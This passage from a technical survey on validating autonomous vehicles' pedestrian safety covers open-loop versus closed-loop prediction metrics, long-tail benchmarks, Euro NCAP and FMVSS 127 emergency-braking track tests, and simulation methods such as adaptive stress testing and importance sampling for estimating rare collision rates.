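Changing the planner prevented more collisions than perfecting the forecasts did. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini also had the best overall driving score of the trained predictors, although it has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger error. The collision counts are too small to rank the predictors, and the other road users replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the car. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a difference of a few centimetres in benchmark error matters to safety.

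Open-loop scores for planners have the same weakness. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) measured how far one network's plans were from the path a human driver had taken. The median distance was 1.2 m in simulated drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in drives that the car completed. The worst behaviour was concentrated in the middle of the planned path, which final displacement error does not measure.

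In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. A second open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, correlated much more strongly with closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It checks each plan for collisions, road departures, short times to collision, discomfort and lack of progress.

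That result is encouraging, but the part of the NAVSIM score that best predicted closed-loop results was progress along the route, at 0.83. The figure for avoiding collisions was only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored about 98% or more on it. Under one of the two closed-loop protocols, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5 and driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so two penalties for slowness lower the score about as much as hitting a pedestrian. A developer concerned with pedestrians should therefore read the collision counts separately.

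### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Another way to improve open-loop scoring is to weight each prediction error by how much it changes what the car would do. The analyst runs the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with what actually happened, and compares the two plans. Tran and colleagues describe two such measures. Planning KL divergence, designed for object detection, compares the plan based on detected objects with the plan based on the true objects. CAPO, a control-aware measure, gives more weight to errors about road users who cause the car to react more strongly.

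Such a measure barely penalises a wrong forecast for someone walking away from the road, but heavily penalises omitting "steps out" for the woman at the kerb. The score depends on the planner, though. If the planner follows only the most likely future, the measure would not penalise the omission. Developers who later switched to a more careful planner would have to score the predictor again.

Tran and colleagues also object that these measures still use recorded reactions. In their experiments, counting only the road users who might affect the plan improved the correlation with driving performance by about 0.2. Measuring the error during simulated drives improved the correlation by 0.8 with one planner and 1.2 with the other, but this method depends on simulated road users behaving realistically.

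### Long-tail benchmarks

JAAD-all and PIE together contain about 4,400 pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back into the car's path, the two datasets are more likely than not to contain no example. Several recent benchmarks therefore collect rare events, known as the long tail.

| Benchmark | Size | How its makers chose the cases |
|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E, from Waymo | 4,021 segments, about 12 hours | Situations with a frequency below 0.03% |
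| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 s | Bad weather, road closures, accidents, unusual manoeuvres |
| nuReasoning | 30-second clips | A vision-language model rated each clip from 1 to 10 |
| Agent-driven simulation | Over 230 scenarios of more than 50 types | Annotators drew on their own driving experience |

*WOD-E2E* (2025) scores planned trajectories against the preferences of human raters, which allows for more than one good response, but the test is still open-loop. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset that counts night driving as part of the long tail, although 88% of its scenarios are in daylight. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs closed-loop but excludes scenario types that depend mainly on appearance, so it would be a poor test of whether a car recognises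 someone in a bulky costume.

The selection method in *nuReasoning* (2026) could exclude some of the most important pedestrian cases. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed how the car drove. If a person stepped out and the car failed to react, this rule would exclude the clip. The rating model also receives only one frame per second, so it could miss a child who darts out from behind a van less than a second before impact.

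It is unclear how many pedestrian cases these benchmarks contain, because their makers organise them mostly by situation. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which generates extra training data for rare events, reports closed-loop results for complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but gives no separate figure for pedestrians. Even if a tenth of the segments in WOD-E2E depended on a pedestrian, dividing them equally among six rare behaviours would leave only 67 segments for each. A system that passed all 67 could still fail up to about 4.5% of the time on that behaviour, at the 95% confidence level.

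### How to use a benchmark score

Benchmark scores are most useful for comparing versions of one predictor. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo which found that, within one family of networks, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop loss fell, but this relationship did not hold between different designs. A team that retrains its predictor can therefore stop and investigate if the score gets worse, and go on to closed-loop tests if it clearly improves.

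For that purpose, the team should keep the data and protocol fixed and choose scores that match what the planner needs. It should report recall at a false-alarm rate the planner can tolerate for crossing predictions, and log loss alongside best-of-six error for trajectories. Both tasks need separate figures for night-time and for rare groups, each with its number of cases.

A benchmark score can also be a reason to reject a predictor. A more elaborate network is hard to justify if it finds fewer crossing pedestrians than an older version at the same rate of false alarms, or if a car using it drives no better than one that assumes pedestrians keep a constant velocity in the same simulator. But even a high score, such as a recall of 88% on PIE, doesn't measure how often a car will avoid a pedestrian, because some of the people the predictor misses will be too far away to be in danger, and some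 of those it finds will appear too late for the car to stop.

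## Choosing test scenarios and running them on a track

To find out whether a car stops in time, a developer has to choose a situation, stage it and let the car respond. The choice matters as much as the staging, because the tests can reveal only failures that occur in the situations chosen.

### A child behind a van, at three levels of detail

Engineers describe test situations at three levels, following a scheme from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a child runs into the road from behind a parked van as a car approaches". A logical scenario expresses the description as parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to one value from its range.

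| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario | Values in a modest grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10–60 km/h | 40 km/h | 6 |
| Child's speed | 4–13 km/h | 10 km/h | 4 |
| Gap between the car's side and the van | 0.5–2 m | 1 m | 4 |
| Timing, as the point across the car's front that would hit the child if nobody braked | 10–90% of the width | 50% | 5 |
| Light | 0.2–2,000 lux | 0.2 lux | 3 |

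Only a concrete scenario can be run on a track, and it also needs a rule for passing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. A car that touches a child at 5 km/h fails if the rule is "no contact" but passes if the rule is "no impact above 10 km/h".

Calling a scenario "concrete" can be ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix attributes, such as speed, from those that fix whole trajectories. A test can fix the child's trajectory but not the car's, because the car has to be free to brake.

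The grid in the table contains 6 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,440 concrete scenarios. Testing each one three times takes 4,320 runs, or 108 days at 40 runs a day. Halving the step between values raises the number of scenarios to 24,255, and the step can always be halved again because each range contains infinitely many values.

Tests can miss a dangerous case even when the values they try are closely spaced. In the earlier example of the woman at the kerb, the car at 25 mph would hit her only if she took her first step within a particular 0.23 s window. Tests that varied her timing at half-second intervals would miss that window more often than not. Software can search for such windows in simulation, where each run costs very little.

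### Where scenarios come from

Crash databases show which situations kill people. NHTSA's crash types separate a dart-out from a dash in plain view, which gives a developer two functional scenarios and a count for each. But police write their reports after the crash and seldom know whether the pedestrian hesitated, looked at the car or turned back. The databases also mostly record the mistakes of human drivers. A person rarely mistakes a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle, or forgets an officer's signal because a lorry has passed between them, so crash counts would have given developers little warning that a self-driving car could make either error.

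Recorded driving adds encounters that ended safely. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how an analyst extracts concrete scenarios from a recorded drive and assigns each to a logical scenario, creating a new logical scenario if necessary. Recordings capture pedestrians hesitating and retreating well if these behaviours are common enough, but, like the benchmark datasets, they may contain no examples of rare events such as falls. If the car's own perception system selects the encounters, the catalogue will also omit those with people the system failed to detect.

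Experts can list hazards that have not happened yet, such as a wheelchair user in fog or someone in a bulky costume. They are worse at anticipating chains of events, particularly ones as far-fetched as the San Francisco crash seemed to Cruise's staff. Their lists also don't show how often each hazard is likely to occur, so a developer can't use them to tell which hazards deserve the most track time.

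ISO 34502, published in 2022, offers a method for finding scenarios. It sorts the causes of danger into limits on perception, disturbances from traffic and disturbances to vehicle control. For the child behind the van, these might be the van blocking the view, the child running out and a wet road, which the developer can then combine into scenarios. However, ISO wrote the standard for limited-access highways, where there are few pedestrians, so anyone testing a city robotaxi has to add pedestrian behaviours themselves. The standard also concentrates on situations that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. That is a sensible limit on what to demand of a developer, but it can leave out the strangest events, such as a person landing in the lane after another car has hit them.

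A developer needs all of these sources because each misses different cases. A pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road is hard to find in crash reports but may be in the recordings. An officer hidden by traffic may appear in neither, in which case an expert has to think of the scenario.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of listed scenarios that have at least one test. Within a logical scenario, a developer can count the share of grid cells tested or, to save time, the share of pairs of values tested. In the child's grid, covering every pair takes at least 30 tests, because car speed and timing alone form 30 pairs. But 30 tests cover at most 30 of the 90 combinations of car speed, timing and light, so they could miss a failure that occurs only when all three are unfavourable.

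Another way to check the list of scenarios is to use recordings to measure what share of real encounters with pedestrians fit a scenario on it. Even if 99.9% fit, a fleet that passed 100,000 pedestrians a day would still have 100 encounters a day that the list doesn't cover.

Statisticians can also estimate how much the recordings have not yet shown. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about

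n₁ / N

where N is the number of recorded encounters and n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. With 20 such types in 100,000 encounters, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. The estimate assumes that future streets resemble the recorded ones, and it depends on how finely the analyst sorts. If a child who stops halfway goes under "child crosses", that encounter never counts as new. Nor does the estimate give any idea of how dangerous the new types will be.

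None of these measures can show that the tests cover the unknown cases, because each compares the tests with an existing list, set of ranges or collection of recordings. A developer could run all 1,440 tests in the child's grid and learn nothing about a child who runs out, notices the car and freezes, since the grid has no parameter for stopping.

### The Euro NCAP tests and the US rule

Regulators and rating organisations use a small, fixed set of scenarios to assess automatic emergency braking. A platform carries a dummy with moving legs into the car's path, timed so that the car would hit the dummy without braking. The table compares the tests in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) with those in the US rule, FMVSS 127, as set out in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A speed of 60 km/h is 37 mph.

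| Dummy | Car's speed, Euro NCAP | Car's speed, US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the near side at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult crossing from the far side at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 10–60 km/h, day |
| Child from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 10–50 km/h, day |
| Adult walking ahead in the lane at 5 km/h | 10–80 km/h, day and night | 10–65 km/h, day and night |
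| Adult standing in the lane | – | 10–55 km/h, day and night |
| Adult crossing as the car turns | 10–25 km/h | – |

Under the US rule, the car must warn the driver, brake by itself and avoid any contact with the dummy, at any speed in the range that NHTSA chooses. Euro NCAP can give partial credit when a car hits a crossing dummy. Avoiding the dummy earns full marks for that cell of the grid, and the mark falls to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then zero as the impact speed rises. When the car is turning, any contact scores zero. For the adult walking ahead, the tests at 70 and 80 km/h cover only the warning, which must come at least 1.7 s before impact.

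The manufacturer predicts the result in every Euro NCAP cell, and a laboratory checks a few chosen at random. The child scenario has 36 cells, one for each combination of six speeds, three points on the car's front, and day or night. The laboratory normally runs ten of them, five by day. If the predictions were wrong in two of the 18 daytime cells, those five runs would miss both about half the time.

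The US and Euro NCAP night tests use different lighting. The US tests take place at 0.2 lux or less, roughly the light of a full moon, once with low beams and once with high beams. According to Driving Vision News, an earlier version of Euro NCAP's night tests mostly used street lights, which made low beams less important. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol still specifies lighting for the night crossings and rules out street lights only for the test with an adult walking ahead of the car. Neither set of tests includes rain or fog on the track. The US rule excludes these conditions, while Euro NCAP accepts the manufacturer's own road data for them.

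A fixed set of tests also encourages manufacturers to tune their cars to it. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's Michiel van Ratingen said the organisation had to move away from "single point optimisations". It now adds small variations, called robustness layers. The laboratory may move the dummy 3 km/h faster, shorten its run-up by a quarter or angle its path by up to 20 degrees. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) also covers clutter, different obstructions and glare. These variations are an improvement, but they account for only one of the ten points the protocol gives for pedestrians.

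Euro NCAP describes the child as running, although 5 km/h is walking pace. In the US version, the parked vehicles can stand as close as 2.2 m to the centre of the car's path, so a dummy moving at 5 km/h comes into view about 1.6 s before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h is then 22 m away and needs 20.7 m to stop, braking as in the earlier examples. At 60 km/h it would need 28 m and have only 26 m, which may be why the US test speeds end at 50 km/h. A child running at 10 km/h would be visible for only 0.8 s, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit her at about 42 km/h.

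In emergency-braking tests, a driver or a robot holds the car at the test speed until the emergency system intervenes. That is fair for testing the brakes' response, but a self-driving car chooses its own speed, and in Santa Monica that was the choice most worth examining. To test it, a developer has to let the ADS drive past the parked vehicles at the speed it chooses, including on runs when no child appears. Approval of driverless cars falls under separate rules.

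The US rule also tests for false alarms, but only with a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. A system that braked hard for everyone standing at a kerb could still comply with the rule. A developer should therefore add runs in which the dummy walks up to the kerb and stops.

### The rule's status and recent results

FMVSS 127 is law, but manufacturers do not have to comply yet. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA completes the change, as Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, although Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* treats the extension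 as settled. NHTSA is also considering changes to the tests.

The carmakers' lawsuit against the rule is still pending, according to the Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The carmakers say the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology, though the requirement they single out in the report is stopping for other vehicles at 62 mph. NHTSA had estimated that the whole rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The agency also planned to add pedestrian braking to its star ratings with 2026 models, but postponed the change by a model year (NHTSA, 2025).

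NHTSA justifies the proposed delay by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) look better. IIHS gave awards to 63 vehicles in its first 2026 announcement, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier, even though it had made the pedestrian requirement for its top award stricter.

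The two sets of results are compatible because the IIHS tests have a lower top speed. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* lists crossings at 12 and 25 mph, with the adult in the dark and the child in daylight. The US rule goes up to 37 mph for an adult crossing in the dark, and braking from 37 mph takes more than twice the distance needed from 25 mph.

Older IIHS results show that a score can be badly misleading outside the test's conditions. When the institute first rated pedestrian braking at night, 12 vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit. Carrier Management (2022) reported that eight of them had earned one of the two highest ratings in daylight. On the road, pedestrian braking had reduced pedestrian crashes by more than a quarter overall, but equipped cars were no safer than others on unlit roads at night. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*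 reports that most vehicles with the middle rating avoided the dummy at lower speeds with their high beams on but struggled with low beams.

Manufacturers have improved their systems since then, and the current IIHS rating combines daytime and nighttime tests. The redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 earned the top grade, "good", according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*. That grade is better evidence about dark roads than the old daylight ratings, at least for the speeds and movements in the test.

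### What a dummy leaves out

A dummy's motion is easy to predict. Under the US rule, its legs start moving when the platform does. The dummy reaches full speed within 1.5 m and then holds it to within 0.4 km/h, moving in a straight line at right angles to the car's path. A predictor that assumes constant velocity will be almost exactly right once the dummy is moving.

Real pedestrians hesitate, glance at the car, speed up or turn back. A dummy has no gaze to detect, so a predictor that relies on gaze might do worse with a dummy than with a person. Some of the people in the crossing videos described earlier reacted to the car, but a dummy doesn't. A track test with a dummy therefore leaves out pedestrians who would wait for the car and those who would step into the road because it slowed down.

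The dummy's steady walk also makes some tests easier to pass. Suppose a car at 40 km/h starts braking at 2.4 m/s² when it is 2 s from a dummy crossing at 5 km/h. The car reaches the crossing point 0.9 s later than it would have without braking, just after the dummy has left its path, and drives past at about 15 km/h. It would have hit a person who froze in the lane at the last moment, but both organisations would record that it avoided the dummy, just as if it had stopped.

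A developer can reproduce some of these movements by mounting a dummy on a self-propelled platform that stops halfway or reverses. But an engineer decides when the dummy turns back, so the test measures how well the car handles that movement, not how often real people make it. Changing the dummy's appearance is easier, as Thatcham showed by having one push a bicycle. Euro NCAP uses only approved dummies in its standard runs and relies on manufacturers' road data for pedestrians who look different.

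The advantage of a track test is that it uses the real car. The cameras receive real light from dark clothing, the computer takes its actual processing time, and the brakes and tyres respond as they would on a dry road. A simulation has to model all of this, and a small error can reverse the result. In the US child test at 50 km/h, a simulation that assumed a 0.5 s delay would predict that the car stops 1.3 m short of the dummy. If the real delay were 0.8 s, the car on the track would hit the dummy at about 23 km/h.

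## Searching for rare collisions in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of pedestrian encounters overnight, but if it picks them at random, almost none will end in a collision. Suppose a car hits one pedestrian in a million. A developer who simulates N random encounters, a method called Monte Carlo sampling, can estimate that probability p with a relative error ε of about 1/√(Np). O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs this requires:

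N ≈ 1/(p·ε²)

If one run in a million ends in a collision, estimating the collision rate with an error of 10% takes 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.1²) = 100 million runs. They would contain about 100 collisions, and a count of 100 typically varies by 10 through chance alone. At 1.2 minutes per run, the average in one study of emergency braking, these runs would take one computer 228 years, or 1,000 computers 12 weeks. Engineers would have to repeat them after any software change that might affect the result.

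A developer may want examples of collisions to help fix the car, or an estimate of how often collisions happen to decide whether the car is safe enough. Most of the faster methods only provide examples. They make collisions far more common in the simulator than on the road, so the share of runs that end in a collision does not indicate the real rate.

### Changing what a recorded pedestrian did

Developers can save runs by starting from a real encounter. They load a recorded drive into the simulator, let the driving software control the car, and change something the pedestrian did, such as when she set off or whether she stopped. Volvo's 20 versions of Elaine Herzberg's approach were a small test of this kind.

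The woman in the earlier example waited at the kerb in the recording. The developer can replay the scene 30 times over a 3 s period, making her step out and then stop in the lane, starting 0.1 s later each time. A car that holds 25 mph hits her only if she sets off within the 0.23 s window calculated earlier, so two or three of the 30 replays end in a collision. If she instead had the realistic 5% chance of stepping out, at a random moment in the same 3 s, it would take about 260 runs per collision.

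The collision rate in the replays is about 8%, but only because the developer forced the pedestrian to step out every time. Multiplying by the 5% chance that she steps out gives the earlier figure of 0.4%. Without that 5%, the replays show that a collision is possible but not how likely it is.

In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of changes to a scenario. Their program adds road users or alters their paths step by step, and learns by trial and error which edits raise the risk. A second network, trained on existing data, penalises edits that look unlikely.

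Replay becomes less reliable the further the simulated car gets from the recorded car's position. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, a recorded vehicle behind the simulated car will not slow down and may drive through it. The simulator also has to generate what the sensors would have picked up from the car's new position.

### Search-based testing

A search can also build scenarios from scratch. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a search-based test by the system under test, the range of allowed inputs, one or more fitness functions that score each run, and a rule for deciding whether the run passed. The fitness function guides the search by measuring how close a run came to failure, which a pass alone doesn't show. If the score includes the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, a miss by half a metre counts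 as closer to failure than a miss by ten metres.

A common type of search imitates evolution:

1. Simulate a set of random scenarios and score them.
2. Keep the most dangerous ones.
3. Create new scenarios by mixing the values of two survivors, such as one's walking speed and the other's starting point, and by changing some values at random.
4. Simulate and score the new scenarios, and repeat until time runs out.

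*Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) applied this to an industrial camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians. The simulated pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The search varied that speed, the pedestrian's heading and starting point, and the car's speed. It scored each run by the time to collision and by the pedestrian's distance from the car and from the zone where the system should give a warning.

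Each simulation took about two minutes, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict the scores and skipped scenarios that looked unpromising. Within half an hour, the search significantly outperformed random sampling. It found cases that the company's experts had not found by hand, in which the system missed a pedestrian in front of the car or detected her just before impact. Adding neural networks did not improve the search by a statistically significant amount, but it made a very poor run less likely.

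The same group moved on to emergency braking in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018). The pedestrian still walked in a straight line, but the search could also vary the road's shape and the weather. A scenario counted as critical if the system detected the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit her at over 30 km/h. The researchers added a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions and directs the search to those where failures are concentrated. Over 15 runs of 24 hours each, this search found 731 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 411 for an evolutionary search without the tree.

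The regions may be more useful to an engineer than the 731 scenarios. One region covered bends with a radius of 15 to 40 m taken at more than about 36 km/h. The company's engineers explained that on such bends a pedestrian enters the camera's view late, which leaves little time to brake.

The search with the tree produced 1,045 distinct scenarios, of which 70% were critical, compared with 58% of those from the search without it. Both searches tested the same braking system, so the difference reflects how well each search found critical scenarios. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the system would fail on a real road.

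Quirks of the simulator can also mislead a search. The same scenario may score differently each time it runs, so the search may favour one that looked dangerous only by chance. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compares remedies, including running each scenario several times. Repetition doesn't help if the simulator makes the same mistake every time, which is a reason to use several simulators, as *Simulator Ensembles* proposes. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) repeated a search of this kind on a different system, a car that parks itself using lidar, with a pedestrian emerging from behind a pillar or parked vehicle.

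### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) chooses a simulated pedestrian's next movement at every time step, so she can hesitate or turn back rather than just walk in a straight line. It searches for the most likely sequence of movements that ends in a collision. Researchers first used AST to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues adapted it to a car approaching a crosswalk.

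Their car used a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead, and treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The pedestrian model was a normal distribution of accelerations centred on zero, which means that on average she kept walking as before. The search works like this:

1. At each step, the search algorithm picks an acceleration for the pedestrian and errors for the car's sensor readings.
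2. The simulator moves everyone forward and charges a penalty of log(1 + M). M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations the choice lies from the average.
3. If the car hits the pedestrian, the run ends with no further penalty. If time runs out first, the penalty is 10,000 plus 1,000 for each unit of distance left between them.
4. Over many runs, the algorithm learns to keep the total penalty low.

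The large penalty at the end makes a collision the priority, and the small ones then favour collisions that need little unusual behaviour.

The search finds only roughly the most likely collision, because its penalty is a proxy for probability. One violent swerve of ten standard deviations has a penalty of log 11 = 2.4, while ten mild deviations of one standard deviation each have a total penalty of 10 × log 2 = 6.9, so the search favours the swerve. Under the normal distribution, the mild sequence is more than 10¹⁹ times as likely. A later version of AST uses M itself as the penalty, but this only makes the two totals equal.

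Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They did not include random sampling. Both algorithms found collisions in all three scenarios, but deep reinforcement learning found more probable ones. In the first scenario, it needed 800,000 simulation steps and tree search needed 491 million, although the figure for tree search is the average for one search multiplied by 100.

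One of the three scenarios exposed a design flaw. The car ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, much as Uber's software did with objects labelled "other". In the other two, the pedestrian caused the collision, and Koren and colleagues acknowledged that designers could not learn from these cases what to improve.

AST also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran it with two cars and two pedestrians, counting any approach within half a metre as a failure. All 25 failures were caused by a pedestrian, typically one who walked up to a car that had already stopped. When they added a reward for paths unlike those already found, the search returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the car came too close to a pedestrian and 6 between the two cars.

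Even a perfect search for the most likely collision would not give the collision rate, which also depends on all the less likely collisions. Suppose the most likely path to a collision has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other paths each have a probability of one in a trillion. Together, those other paths are 1,000 times as likely as the one the search returns.

### Importance sampling

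Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If P(x) is the probability of an encounter x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimated collision rate is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ)·P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, I is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and P/q is the weight of each run.

Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back into the car's path, the car hits 1% of those who do, and it never hits anyone else. The true rate is one in a million. The developer makes the pedestrian turn back in half of 20,000 runs, which gives each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 runs end in a collision, a raw rate of 0.5%. The weighted estimate is

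100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

which is correct, with a standard error of about 10%. Random sampling would have needed 100 million runs to do as well.

This only works if the simulator produces every kind of collision often enough. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 also falls in front of the car, and the car hits 20% of them. The true rate is now three in a million. If the developer leaves falls at their natural frequency, there is a 96% chance that none of the 20,000 runs will contain a collision with someone who fell. The estimate will then stay near one in a million, still with an apparent error of only 10%. In most of the remaining cases, one such collision will occur and, because its weight is 1, raise the estimate to about 51 in a million. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get a precise-looking estimate that is a third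 of the true rate.

The estimate also depends on P. If people really turn back five times as often as the developer assumed, the part of the collision rate due to turning back is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) was an early use of importance sampling for automated vehicles. O'Kelly and colleagues extended the method to a whole driving system on a simulated motorway, with five other vehicles and no pedestrians. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic controlled the other vehicles. To choose q, the program simulated a batch of encounters, shifted q towards the most dangerous few per cent and repeated the process. The resulting q favoured encounters in which other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it sped up.

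This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. The gain was much smaller than in the example, where the developer already knew what to look for. In one comparison, the events had a probability of between one and two in 100,000. After 100,000 runs, the standard error was 45% of the estimate with importance sampling and 71% with random sampling. Learning where to sample had already taken 500,000 runs, so the method would save time in that case only if the developer could reuse those results.

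Importance splitting, an alternative, breaks a rare collision into a series of less rare steps. If one encounter in 100 becomes risky, one risky encounter in 100 becomes a near miss and one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, then one encounter in a million ends in a collision. The simulator copies the runs that reach each stage and drops the others, so each stage needs only enough runs to observe a one-in-100 event. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) applies this method to cars on a three-lane road.

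### Training other road users to cause crashes

A neural network can learn to control the other road users to make the self-driving car crash. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined this with importance sampling. The other road users were all vehicles. They drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network could make one perform a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

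Such a network is hard to train because nearly all driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from it. In one experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then removed the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was close and joined up the rest, which is why the method is called "dense". With this change, the network learned to cause crashes.

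The main simulation covered 400 m of a two-lane motorway. Random sampling needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the trained environment needed 91,000 on average. When a real car drove among virtual traffic on two test tracks, 156 tests were enough on one track and 117 on the other.

Without weighting, the results would have overstated the car's crash rate in ordinary traffic by a factor of about 20,000. The car crashed in 0.32% of tests in the hostile traffic, compared with 1.58 in 10 million in ordinary traffic. The two rates matched only after the researchers weighted each crash by P/q.

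Training an environment to cause more crashes can make it worse at measuring them. In another version of the training, the network learned from the traffic it was currently generating. The crash rate rose during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. The network may have concentrated on the kinds of crash it could already cause, as in the example where the simulator rarely made anyone fall.

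It is unclear how much of the speed-up would carry over to pedestrians. A vehicle in the study could take 33 actions at each step: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. A pedestrian can turn in any direction, stop, fall or run, and calculating the weights requires a realistic probability for each action. Some of these probabilities would be hard to estimate, because recorded traffic contains millions of ordinary lane changes but very few people who turn back in front of a car.

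Recent work has focused on making the hostile behaviour more believable. *AuthSim* (2025) trains an attacking vehicle to make rational manoeuvres that a real driver might make. For pedestrians, *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used real-world data to develop a model that takes evasive action, then generated over 198,000 encounters from eight intersection scenarios. Conflicts became more common as speed rose, and pedestrians gave way more often to cars that were close or fast. These trends match observations of real people, but that does not make the share of conflicts in the dataset an estimate of the rate at a real intersection.

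### Collisions that nobody could avoid

Many engineers object that testing a car against a hostile pedestrian shows little about the car, since the pedestrian can always run into its side as it passes. The AST results support this objection, because pedestrians caused most of those failures. Researchers have responded by limiting what the pedestrian can do, checking whether the car could have avoided the collision, or weighting each collision by its likelihood.

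Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control parameter optimisation*, tested the value of limiting the simulated pedestrian to human-like behaviour. Earlier researchers had trained a "suicidal pedestrian" to collide with cars and built a jaywalker that dashed out, froze or retreated according to fixed rules. Wang and colleagues instead used a model of human perception and decision-making, with different settings for different people. They simulated 100 of these people at a zebra crossing and searched for the moment in the car's approach that was most dangerous for each. Eight came within 1.5 s of the car, measured as the time between one passing the point where their paths crossed and the other reaching it.

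The researchers then adjusted the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop, using three sets of pedestrians in turn. They scored each setting on the 100 human-like cases.

| Car's setting | Shortest gap | Runs with braking above 2.5 m/s² | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on the dangerous human-like cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random human-like cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
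| Tuned on the jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the jaywalker made the car over-cautious. The car did brake sharply more often than with either human-like set, but it also kept every gap above the 1.5 s limit and added a quarter of a second per encounter. Many developers would accept that trade-off. The comparison also favours the setting tuned on dangerous human-like cases, because those cases were among the 100 used for scoring. It does show that tuning on random cases was not enough, since the car still came within 1.23 s of someone.

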